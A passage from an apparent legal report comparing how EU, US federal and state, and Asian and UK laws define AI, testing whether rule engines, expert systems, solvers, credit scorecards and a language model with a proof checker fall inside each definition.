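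The bank cited paragraph 42 as a place where the Commission could add the clarification, which suggests that the paragraph does not clearly exclude regression. In July the legislators changed neither the definition nor Annex III, the list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring. This doesn't prove that they wanted to include regression, but many lenders use it to score borrowers, and excluding it would defeat much of the purpose of the entry on credit scoring. A scorecard based on regression is therefore probably an AI system, though a lender can make a credible argument that it isn't.

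Many existing scorecards will avoid the high-risk duties for some time in either case. In a footnote to paragraph 42, the Commission mentions an exemption for systems already in use before 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved that cutoff to the date when the high-risk rules start to apply, which is 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. A private lender's scorecard already in use before then becomes subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The scorecard that SCHUFA introduced in March 2026 could benefit from this exemption.

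### Learned rules in a frozen table

A scorecard's points are fixed before a lender uses it, as are the rules in a decision tree that has been turned into a list of conditions. Villalobos-Quesada writes that SPIDeRR, the questionnaire tool for rheumatic diseases, inferred during development, when a program estimated its weights. In use, it adds up stored values, which a person could do by hand, so she describes its inference at that stage as "very limited". She doesn't firmly say whether SPIDeRR is an AI system, but she doubts that it matches any of the Commission's excluded examples.

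Under paragraph 10 of the Guidelines, inference in the building phase can be enough for a system to count as AI. One can argue instead that only the product in use should count, because the Act regulates products that companies sell or use. The Guidelines' view is better, because almost every neural network on the market has fixed parameters while it runs, and a rule that ignored training would exclude most of machine learning.

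The origin of a table can therefore matter more than its content. If a committee writes twenty conditions for granting a loan, recital 12 excludes the program that applies them. If a decision-tree program derives the same twenty conditions from repayment records, the system is at Level 3a and inside the definition. An inspector who sees only the conditions would need the development records to tell the two apart. If the lender prints the learned table and clerks add up the points on paper, the Act no longer applies, because the definition requires a machine-based system.

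### Simulations with learned parts

In paragraph 43, the European Commission excludes from the definition of AI physics-based models that use machine learning to estimate processes such as cloud processes and turbulence. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks and uses physical equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Cloud droplets are far too small for these blocks, and calculating their behaviour in detail takes a long time, so developers can train a neural network to estimate it and feed the estimates into the equations.

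This exclusion conflicts with Poretschkin's rule that a system takes the level of its highest-level part, since a neural network is at Level 4. The Commission's reason, in paragraph 45, is that the learned part improves computational performance and doesn't adjust how the system makes decisions. Linklaters finds the exclusion of mathematical optimisation odd, because many AI tools are "inherently just solving optimisation problems", and extends the criticism to physics-based systems.

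A sensible version of the exclusion would depend on whether the established method would give essentially the same answer if it had enough time. Suppose a trained network tells a solver which variable to try first. This can save hours but can't change whether a solution exists, so the network doesn't strengthen the case for calling the solver AI. This fits paragraph 42, in which the Commission mentions learned "heuristics, or search strategies" that speed up optimisation. A chess program that scores positions with a trained network is different, because the network changes which moves it plays. The pairing of Claude and Lean is also different, because a proof checker alone would never produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however long it ran.

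The Commission's satellite example does not pass this test. In paragraph 44, machine learning predicts how much network traffic each region will have, and the system distributes power and bandwidth accordingly. A different prediction leads to a different distribution, so the learned part affects more than speed. The Commission excludes the system anyway and mentions that it performs similarly to established methods. Similar performance is a poor criterion, because a neural network that scored borrowers about as accurately as an old scorecard would also meet it. The Commission also weakens the exclusion in paragraph 45, where it concludes only that such systems "may be excluded". Developers can rely on paragraph 43 for a simulation that closely resembles the weather example, but they should be careful about extending it to other systems.

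### Conventional code written by a language model

Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", but language models now write large amounts of conventional software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The new Bun is ordinary software with no trained model, but natural persons did not write most of its instructions.

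Bun must meet Article 3(1), including the requirement to infer, to count as AI. Falling outside the recital's exclusion isn't enough, because the recital excludes systems based solely on human rules but doesn't classify all other systems as AI. The same applies to paragraph 46, in which the European Commission describes basic data processing as following "fixed human-programmed rules". Code from Claude doesn't literally fit that description, but the description covers only one group of excluded systems.

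A literal reader could argue that the inference took place in the building phase, because Claude is an AI system that received input and derived algorithms from it, which is close to the wording of recital 12. The fact that Claude, not Bun, did the inferring does not by itself exclude Bun from the definition. The program that fits a credit scorecard is also separate from the scorecard the lender uses, and the scorecard can still be AI.

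The better answer depends on where the content of the rules came from. In Sumner's project, people had already decided what Bun should do when they wrote the Zig version, and Claude's job was to translate that behaviour into another language. Compilers also translate human instructions into machine code, and people are still considered to have defined the result. The same reasoning covers a benefits rule engine that Claude codes from a statute, since the legislators set the conditions. If Claude misreads the statute, the rule engine is faulty, but the error doesn't make it an AI system.

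The opposite view would also have absurd effects. Under Article 4, every company that ran its website on Bun would have to support its staff's understanding of AI because of how Bun was written.

The harder case is a lender who asks a language model to "write a program that decides who gets a loan" and gives it no criteria. The model selects the facts, limits and weights based on patterns in its training data. The program may be only thirty lines of plain conditions, but no person decided what those conditions should be. Under Poretschkin's general test, a system can infer if data at least partly shaped how it turns inputs into outputs and people did not fully specify this beforehand. The loan program arguably passes, although Poretschkin's scale has no level for rules that come from another model's training. The exclusion for rules defined by people gives the lender little help unless reading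 and approving the thirty lines counts as defining them, which the legislators did not address.

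## How do US federal and state laws treat systems built from rules?

The United States has no general AI act. Congress defined AI in two statutes that mainly organise the government's own work, and the White House narrowed one of these definitions for federal agencies. States and cities wrote their own definitions for hiring, privacy and other purposes. The treatment of software built from hand-written rules therefore depends on who runs it and why. A federal agency doesn't have to treat a rule engine for benefits as AI. But a private insurer in Colorado that decides claims with a similar program will have duties towards its customers from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit delays the law.

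### Two definitions from Congress

The older definition is section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. It consists of five alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one. Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019) and Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* reproduce the wording, which covers:

1. a system that can work in "varying and unpredictable circumstances" with little human supervision, or one that gets better as it learns from data;
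2. a system that solves tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception, cognition or planning;
3. a system whose design imitates human thought or behaviour, with "cognitive architectures and neural networks" as examples;
4. techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", of which machine learning is one;
5. a system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent that achieves goals through planning, reasoning and decision making.

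The list resembles a scheme in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which sorts definitions of AI by whether a system thinks or acts, and whether it does so rationally or like a human. Two companion bills of December 2017, H.R. 4625 and S. 2217, had already expressed similar ideas. Congressional Research Service (2018) cited them when the government had no official definition of AI. The bills mentioned "knowledge representation" and "automated reasoning", which are central to symbolic AI. Neither term appears in section 238(g), although its fifth alternative kept "planning" and "reasoning".

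Congress wrote the definition as a stopgap. It applied only for the purposes of section 238, which also required the defence secretary to produce a definition by 13 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). But Congress reused the definition in the AI in Government Act of 2020, and it now determines which software civilian agencies must manage as AI.

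Most of the six test systems qualify under the statute alone. The medical expert system meets the second alternative because diagnosis requires human-like cognition. The chess program meets the fifth because it plans ahead and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. That is close to the textbook meaning of acting rationally. A solver probably meets the fourth, since working out what follows from a set of conditions is a cognitive task. A proof checker might too, but only if comparing each step with a list of permitted rules counts as a cognitive task.

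The benefits engine is harder to classify because of the problem McCarthy complained about. Congress didn't specify whether the second alternative describes a task as a person would perform it or as the machine performs it. A clerk needs some cognition to decide whether a claimant is entitled to a supplement, so the engine is AI on the first reading, but so is a pocket calculator. On the other reading, the engine only compares two pairs of numbers, which is hardly human-like cognition.

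The first alternative describes the credit scorecard poorly, because the learning was done by the program that fitted the table, and the finished table can't learn. The fourth describes it better, since it covers techniques, and judging whether someone will repay a loan is a cognitive task.

The second federal definition comes from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates government research. The definition, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) (U.S. Code, 2024), begins with nearly the same sentence as the OECD's 2019 definition, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces. Congress left out the OECD's sentence about autonomy and added one about how AI systems work. The added sentence, which appears in full in the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a system that perceives environments, abstracts its perceptions into models "through analysis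 in an automated manner", and uses "model inference" to formulate options.

These steps also came from the OECD, whose expert group described them in 2019. The group wrote that the abstraction could happen automatically, for example with machine learning, "or manually", but Congress kept only the automatic method. This matters for symbolic systems because knowledge engineers build models by hand.

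The omission doesn't necessarily exclude them. The first sentence states what AI "means", and the sentence about the three steps can be read as describing typical systems. But courts usually try to give every part of a statute effect, and without the three steps the definition would cover almost any program that produces a decision. One could also argue that a hand-written program abstracts automatically while it runs. For example, the expert system turns a fever and a stiff neck into "suspected meningitis", which is a small model of the patient. The expert system and the chess program are therefore uncertain cases. The benefits engine probably fails because it makes no model of anything, and the scorecard probably passes because a program derived its weights from data.

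The choice between the two definitions can look accidental. President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI uses the definition in section 9401(3), but his budget office's main memorandum implementing the order uses the one in section 238(g).

### The White House exclusion for human-defined rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tells federal agencies how to manage their own AI. In March 2024, under President Biden, it issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with the current memorandum, M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* confirms the replacement, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency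 Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) relies on M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI.

Both memoranda adopt the definition in section 238(g) but add "technical context" that excludes much of what the statute seems to include. M-25-21 excludes robotic process automation and any other system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Robotic process automation is software that operates other programs through their screens, for example by copying invoice numbers from emails into a form. OMB also excludes systems that learn only by repeating "an observed practice exactly as it was conducted", such as a tool that records a clerk's clicks and replays them without generalising to new cases.

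The benefits engine is clearly outside this definition. The expert system probably is too, since its behaviour comes from if-then rules that doctors supplied and a procedure that engineers wrote. Recital 12 of the EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion, but it also includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which is why expert systems probably count as AI in Europe. OMB does not expressly include those approaches. The subfields it lists as examples of AI are all kinds of machine learning, except generative AI, which today depends on machine learning. The list is open, so a symbolic system could still qualify in principle.

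The most natural reading of what it means for rules to define behaviour excludes both the chess program and the solver. People wrote every rule that leads to the move or the solution, even though nobody wrote down the result itself. The code and the position together fix the move, and a trained network is just as fixed while it runs, but people didn't choose the network's numerical weights.

This reading fits poorly with the statute that OMB is interpreting. Congress included systems that achieve goals by planning and reasoning, and it named cognitive architectures, which are programs that imitate the structure of human thought. Soar, a well-known example, starts from if-then rules that people write, although it can also learn new ones. A memorandum can't narrow a statute, so an agency could argue that a sophisticated planner is still AI under section 238(g). But agencies have little reason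 to argue for a reading that gives them more paperwork, and OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a court is unlikely to resolve the conflict.

OMB is much clearer than the European Commission about simple statistical models. It treats no system as "too simple to qualify" as AI, even if the system has few parameters, uses a basic type of model or was trained on little data. A scorecard built with logistic regression is AI if a federal lending programme uses it, whereas its status in the EU is unsettled. If officials set the points themselves, OMB's exclusion for human-defined rules applies.

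The classification matters most for what OMB calls high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and give people a chance to appeal to a human. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it diagnoses patients or decides who gets federal benefits. A veterans' hospital would need to take these steps for a diagnostic program that learned from patient records, but probably not for an expert system that gives the same diagnoses and makes the same errors.

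M-25-21 also treats hybrid systems differently from EU law, whose high-risk requirements cover the whole product. OMB's requirements apply to functionality that "implements or is reliant on AI", not to the whole information system around it. If an agency pairs a language model that drafts benefit decisions with a hand-written checker, the requirements cover the drafting, but the checker itself doesn't implement AI. It arguably doesn't rely on AI either, even though it has nothing to check without the model's drafts, just as a spell checker doesn't rely on AI when someone runs it on a chatbot's text. In practice, though, an agency can hardly test the drafting without also testing which drafts the checker lets through.

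M-25-21 takes a separate definition of "AI system" from the Advancing American AI Act. That definition excludes common commercial products in which AI is embedded, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". Congress evidently thought that navigation products contain AI. This is only weak support for counting search as AI, because although finding the shortest route is a classic search problem, these products may also use machine learning to predict traffic.

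### Predictive and evidence-based tools in health software

Federal health officials distinguished more clearly between learned and hand-written software, but they are now removing most of the distinction's consequences. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health record software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians nonetheless use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

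ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, divided software that supports clinical decisions into two groups. A predictive tool uses algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data" to produce an output such as a prediction or recommendation. An evidence-based tool also appears in a clinician's workflow to influence care but doesn't meet that definition. Developers had to meet the new criterion by the end of 2024, and ONC left out simple links to reference material, as HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023) explains.

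The medical expert system is evidence-based under this rule because its knowledge came from doctors rather than training data. A table of points that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital is predictive if a statistical procedure set the points, even if a nurse could add them up by hand. HTI-1 thus avoids the EU definition's difficulties of deciding what "infer" means and how many rules amount to reasoning, because the classification depends only on whether data shaped the model.

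Disclosure requirements depended on a tool's origin. Developers had to disclose 31 facts, known as source attributes, about a predictive tool but only 13 about an evidence-based one. Yet a clinician can have as much trouble with a guideline of several hundred interacting rules as with a regression on five variables.

On 26 October 2026 ONC finalised a rule called HTI-5. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), it removes the 31 source attributes and the duty to apply risk management to predictive tools. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that other federal rules should cover the safety of algorithms. Most public comments opposed the removal. Nonalgorithmic thinks ONC was right about clinicians but wrong about who the disclosures were for, since hospital purchasing and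 safety teams could use them before choosing a tool.

The final rule cuts less than the proposal did. ONC first planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, but it ended up removing 14 and revising seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Most of the changes take effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the HTI-1 duties are still in force in early December. The law firm Reed Smith noted that under the proposal, certified software would still have to support both kinds of tool, so the two categories may remain after the extra duties for learned tools have gone.

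### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias. It covers a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that issues a simple output, such as a score, and substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. The city council didn't define any of these four techniques, so an expert system for hiring could have been covered as "artificial intelligence."

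The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection closed off that possibility in its 2023 rules. It defined the four terms together as techniques that generate a prediction or classification and for which a computer "at least in part" identifies the inputs, their relative importance or other parameters to improve accuracy. An earlier draft also required the inputs and parameters to be refined through cross-validation or with training and test data. The department dropped this condition, so the definition also covers models developed without those methods.

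Whether the law covers a hiring scorecard therefore depends on where its points come from. The law does not cover the program if managers decide that a degree is worth 20 points, but it does if a regression on the records of past employees produces the same value.

A hand-written search wouldn't qualify under the New York test either. A solver that assigns 50 applicants to interview panels finds values for many variables, but it doesn't choose the inputs or weights of a model to make its predictions more accurate. The test is therefore narrower than the OECD definition, under which a solver is AI. It is also easier to apply, if the developer can show where the weights came from.

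### California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, took nearly the opposite approach. Its regulations, in force since January 2026, cover technology that processes personal information and "uses computation to replace human decisionmaking" or substantially replace it. By 1 January 2027, businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs or health care, must notify people, explain the technology and in many cases let them opt out.

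The word "computation" covers every technique used in the six test systems, so a bank that rejects applicants with three hand-written rules is covered just like one that uses a neural network. However, the definition excludes technology if an employee knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision and included separate provisions on artificial intelligence. The agency removed both after objections from businesses and politicians. By dropping the AI provisions, it also avoided the argument over whether rule-based systems count as AI. However, the narrower definition excludes a credit score that a loan officer properly considers before deciding.

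The regulations exclude calculators, databases and spreadsheets only if they don't replace human decision-making, so a spreadsheet that automatically rejects every applicant below a certain income is covered. But California's privacy law applies to businesses, so a government office that runs the benefits engine itself has no duties under these regulations.

### What replaced Colorado's AI Act

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, which used wording close to the OECD's 2023 text, including the verb "infers". Legislators moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so the 2024 act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law starts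 on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), avoids the term "artificial intelligence" entirely, as the National Law Review points out. It covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate an output that helps to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The bill lists several such outputs, including scores, rankings and recommendations. It imposes duties only if the technology "materially influences" a decision in one of seven areas, including jobs, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits.

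The new law's coverage of rule-based software is wider and much clearer, because nobody has to show that a program infers anything. It covers an insurer's expert system that rejects claims and a solver that decides which pupils get a place at a private school. It would also cover a program that allocated the places with a scoring heuristic, although the EU might treat the solver and the heuristic program differently. Many commentators describe the new law as narrower, and its duties are lighter. An organisation must tell people that it uses the technology, explain the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

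California's rules apply only where computation replaces human judgment. Colorado's can apply even when a person makes the final decision, provided the system's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it. They would normally cover a scorecard whose result a loan officer weighs against other evidence.

The law excludes some tools by name, including calculators and databases. The 2024 act had a similar list, but its exclusions did not apply when a tool made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The new exclusion for calculators has no such condition, and the legislators didn't define "calculator". A company could therefore argue that a small rule engine is an eligibility calculator. This argument should fail for a program that issues decisions, because accepting it would remove much of what the definition covers, but the wording doesn't rule it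 out.

Technique matters only in the exclusion for spreadsheets. The law excludes a spreadsheet if it requires human analysis and doesn't use machine learning, foundation models or large language models. It covers a spreadsheet that marks applicants as ineligible without anyone analysing the figures, even if the spreadsheet contains only a few formulas.

The law can cover a rule engine while excluding a chatbot. Its definition excludes a system that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language if nobody markets or intends the system for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids such use. A thirty-line program that refuses loans has no equivalent exclusion. This makes sense for a law about decisions, although most people would expect the opposite from a successor to an AI act.

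Whether the bill covers the benefits engine depends partly on who operates it. The covered areas include "essential government services and public benefits", and the bill mentions eligibility and renewal by name. But most of the duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", a phrase that fits a private contractor determining eligibility more easily than a welfare office. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on disclosures and consumers' rights, which could include examples for public benefits.

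Other states still use the OECD-style wording. A Texas act on AI governance and an Illinois law on AI in employment, both in force since January 2026, cover machine-based systems that infer how to generate outputs. Neither legislature explained what "infers" means for hand-written rules. Judges there may consult the OECD's explanations, which support including expert systems, or the EU's, which are less consistent.

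### Training compute and superintelligence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also includes the OECD's idea of inference, but only as the first of several conditions. The law regulates "frontier models", which are foundation models trained using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad dataset, produce general output and be adaptable to many tasks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from 2027, uses the same computing threshold.

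Five of the six test systems are far below this threshold. The benefits engine, the expert system, the chess program and the solver had no training, and the scorecard had very little. Fitting its ten weights to Poretschkin's 105,000 training borrowers takes about a million multiplications for each pass through the data. Even with a hundred passes and several operations per multiplication, the total stays below 10⁹ operations, and the threshold is more than 10¹⁷ times that total.

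The language model with a proof checker is covered if the model alone is large enough and meets the other conditions. Symbolic software used in training may also count towards the total, because California includes the computing used for reinforcement learning. For example, developers can reward a model whenever a proof checker accepts its work. The checker's steps are integer operations, so a developer close to the limit might have to include them, though they would usually add little to the computing used for the neural network.

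Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill defines the systems it would ban by their capabilities. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Unlike a threshold for training compute, a capability test can in principle cover any technique. But a chess program that beats every human is superhuman only at chess, and treating it as a superintelligence would miss the bill's purpose.

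The term "super intelligence" has no settled meaning in the federal government. ONC's HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), uses it for technology that could help exchange medical records.

### Attempts to override state definitions

Federal politicians have tried to limit these state laws, and the definitions they choose would determine which ones could still be enforced. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state and local rules on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". The moratorium used the definition of AI in section 9401(3), and its definition of automated decision systems was almost the same as New York City's, including the list of machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics and AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from the bill.

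That wording would have stopped a state from enforcing a law like Colorado's new one, which covers all computation, against a lender that used a trained model. The state could still have enforced it against a lender that used hand-written rules, unless a court considered those rules to be AI. Any future federal law that overrides state rules on "AI" will also leave simpler software more strictly regulated than AI if the state rules apply to software whether or not it is AI.

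In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override some of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the order left the state definitions unchanged.

### The six test systems under US definitions

Several of these laws apply only to particular uses, so the health, hiring, privacy and Colorado rows describe an organisation that is subject to the law and uses the same technique, without human involvement, to make a decision or recommendation that the law covers. In those rows, "Yes" means that the technique doesn't exclude the system from the law.

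| Definition | Benefits engine | Expert system | Chess program | Solver / proof checker | Credit scorecard | Language model with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238(g) alone | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Probably / unclear | Yes | Yes |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear / probably not | Probably | Yes |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not / no | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not the checker |
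| HTI-1, "predictive" tools | No | No | No | No / no | Yes | Yes |
| New York City hiring law | No | No | No | No / no | Yes | Yes |
| California privacy rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes / yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes, unless it is a "calculator" | Yes | Yes | Yes / yes | Yes | Yes |
| Texas and Illinois, OECD-style | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Probably / unclear | Probably | Yes |
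| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | No / no | No | Only if training used more than 10²⁶ operations |

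## How do other countries draw the line?

Japan, South Korea and Vietnam define AI by comparing it with human mental abilities, a test that an expert system can easily meet. South Korea and Vietnam also mention adaptability, which may exclude such a system. China regulates algorithms by what they do, while a Canadian bill defined AI by listing techniques. The UK has two definitions that treat hand-written software very differently.

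### Human abilities as the test

Japan's AI law of June 2025 defines "artificial intelligence-related technology" instead of AI. The term covers technology that uses artificial means to replace the human intellectual abilities involved in cognition, inference and judgement. It also covers technology for information systems that use such means to process input and produce a result (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025).

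Japan's law treats inference as a human ability that the technology replaces, whereas the OECD text treats it as something the machine does. Applying Japan's law therefore doesn't require deciding whether a machine must infer while people are building it or while they are using it. The medical expert system qualifies because it replaces a doctor's inference and judgement. A solver that allocates pupils to schools probably qualifies because an official would otherwise have to reason about the allocation. The benefits rule engine is harder to classify. It replaces a clerk's judgement about who is entitled to a supplement, but the legislators arguably made that judgement when they set the conditions.

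Legal 500, a guide written by lawyers, calls Japan's definition deliberately broad and technology-neutral. Japanese principles published in 2019 were looser still, equating AI with highly complex information systems in general, according to the *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) from the country's AI Safety Institute. A benefits system with thousands of rules might meet that description more easily than a small scorecard learned from data.

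Japan's law can leave the boundary of AI vague because it contains no penalties. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice. A company therefore has little reason to argue that its rule engine isn't AI.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is stricter. It requires operators of "high-impact" AI to manage risks, be able to explain results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records for five years. The Act defines AI as the electronic reproduction of human mental abilities "such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgment, and understanding of language" (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). To count as an AI system, a system must be based on AI in this sense and infer results, such as predictions or decisions,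 for a given objective.

South Korea reduces the vagueness of "intelligence" by naming particular abilities. Trincado Castán considers the word risky in a legal definition. The words "such as" suggest that one ability can be enough, so a program that reasons but doesn't learn could be AI. The expert system and the solver both reason. The Act requires a human kind of ability but sets no limit on its scale, so the solver could qualify even though it can handle more variables than any person.

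South Korea's Act has no lower limit either, so its definition of AI could cover a pocket calculator, as could section 238(g) in the United States. Excluding such devices depends on the requirement that the system infer results, but the Act does not define inference.

High-impact areas include decisions by public bodies that affect people, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a public service. Checking eligibility is all the benefits engine does, but the duties apply to it only if it is an AI system.

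### Does the software have to adapt?

The Korean Act describes AI systems as having "various levels of autonomy and adaptability". This resembles the OECD's wording, which sets no minimum, so a program with no adaptability could still qualify. A non-binding guideline on operators' duties from the science ministry (MSIT), *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, weakens that reading. It describes adaptability as a property of systems based on machine learning, which can change their own behaviour by interacting with data. The ministry also mentions learning from data when it explains autonomy.

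An operator could conclude from this that hand-written systems are outside the Act. But the ministry also writes that a system's objective can be implicit and can come from rules for particular situations or from training data, which fits a rule-based system well. Elsewhere, the ministry contrasts the AI Act with South Korea's general software law and associates AI with unpredictable results, unclear causes and autonomous learning. On balance, the statute's wording favours including the expert system, but the ministry seems to have had learned systems in mind.

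The credit scorecard is more likely than the expert system to count as AI under this guidance. MSIT counts interaction with data both before and after deployment, and repayment records were used to set the scorecard's points before the lender started using it. Loan assessment is also one of the high-impact areas. An operator who is unsure whether a system is high-impact AI can ask the science minister to confirm.

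*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the US technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends limiting the definition to systems that use machine learning and rely on "parameters unknown to the provider or user". This would exclude expert systems, but the condition about unknown parameters would cause new problems. A neural network's provider can print every parameter but has difficulty understanding what they do together. And if it is enough that the user doesn't know the parameters, a lender could take a learned scorecard out of the definition by publishing its points, even though its decisions would stay the same.

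Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, combines a definition of AI almost identical to South Korea's with a description of AI systems close to the OECD's. The important difference from the EU's definition is in how it treats adaptation. In the translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on the government's website, an AI system is one designed to "have self-adaptation ability after deployment". Under the EU's definition, a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness, which makes it optional.

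Read literally, Vietnam's requirement excludes the benefits engine, the expert system, the chess program, the solver and the scorecard, as well as any language model whose parameters stay fixed after release. The legislators can't have wanted this, since the same law requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images and video, and many of the models that generate them don't learn from use. Vietnamese authorities will probably have to read the phrase loosely. Once they do, little else in the definition excludes an expert system, which reasons and generates recommendations from input.

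The law's definition of a "developer" also gives some support to the looser reading. It includes anyone who designs an algorithm and directly controls its "technical methodology, training data, or model parameters". Because of the "or", an engineer who writes rules and has no training data can be a developer. This is weak evidence, because the definition concerns who built a system, not which systems count as AI.

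Vietnam's implementing rules don't seem to settle where to draw the line. According to a law firm's summary, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), the April decree can exempt internal tools, office software and some back-end systems from the medium- and high-risk categories. These exceptions depend on how people use a system, not on whether anyone trained it. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) reports that a list of high-risk systems in six sectors followed on 15 August.

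### Two definitions in the UK

The UK government made learning central to its AI policy. Its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, describes AI by its adaptivity and autonomy. Developers train an adaptive system, once or continually, and it works by inferring patterns from data. An autonomous system can make some decisions without a human's express intent or continuing control.

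The expert system, the chess program and the solver aren't adaptive in this sense, however well they reason. The scorecard probably is, because a system needs to be trained only once to count as adaptive, even if anyone can read the patterns found in training. The white paper's reasons for choosing these traits were that adaptivity can make a system's logic hard to explain and autonomy can make it hard to say who is responsible for a result. The concern about explaining a system's logic applies less to a short scorecard than to a large set of interacting hand-written rules.

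The white paper is policy, not legislation, and it left regulators free to apply existing law and explain AI in their own fields. The UK does have a binding definition for a narrower purpose. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must notify the government before acquiring certain companies in sensitive sectors, including AI. The 2021 regulations define AI as technology for the "programming or training" of devices or software that perceive environments through data, interpret the data in a way designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions.

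The word "programming" allows the definition to cover software that nobody trained. The regulations list reasoning, planning and problem solving among the cognitive abilities, so the expert system and the chess program probably both qualify. A solver might not, because a set of logical conditions is not obviously an environment that it perceives.

These regulations cover only companies that work on AI for advanced robotics, cyber security, or identifying or tracking things. If a firm's hand-written reasoning program watches a network and decides which connections to block, the white paper's description excludes the program, but a buyer of the firm may have to notify the government. The difference makes sense because the white paper addresses problems that training creates, while the investment rules protect technology that a hostile buyer might want, whatever method it uses.

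### Functions in China

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to online services that use algorithms to give users information, whether or not those algorithms count as intelligent. The rules list five groups of functions: generating or synthesising content, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search and filtering, and scheduling and decision-making.

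Rule-based software can perform all of these. For example, a food-delivery company is scheduling whether it writes one rule that sends each order to the nearest free courier or uses a solver to assign fifty orders at once. The regulations' provision on platforms that manage workers applies to their dispatch algorithms whether or not they were machine-learned. A feed that shows the newest posts first also ranks information, so a literal reading could include it. The definition covers a very broad range of techniques, but only in online information services.

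China's next two sets of rules focused more on learned systems. The deep synthesis rules of January 2023 cover algorithms that produce text, images, sound or virtual scenes, and name deep learning and virtual reality as examples. Virtual reality doesn't require training, so the rules could cover a hand-coded simulation of a street. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

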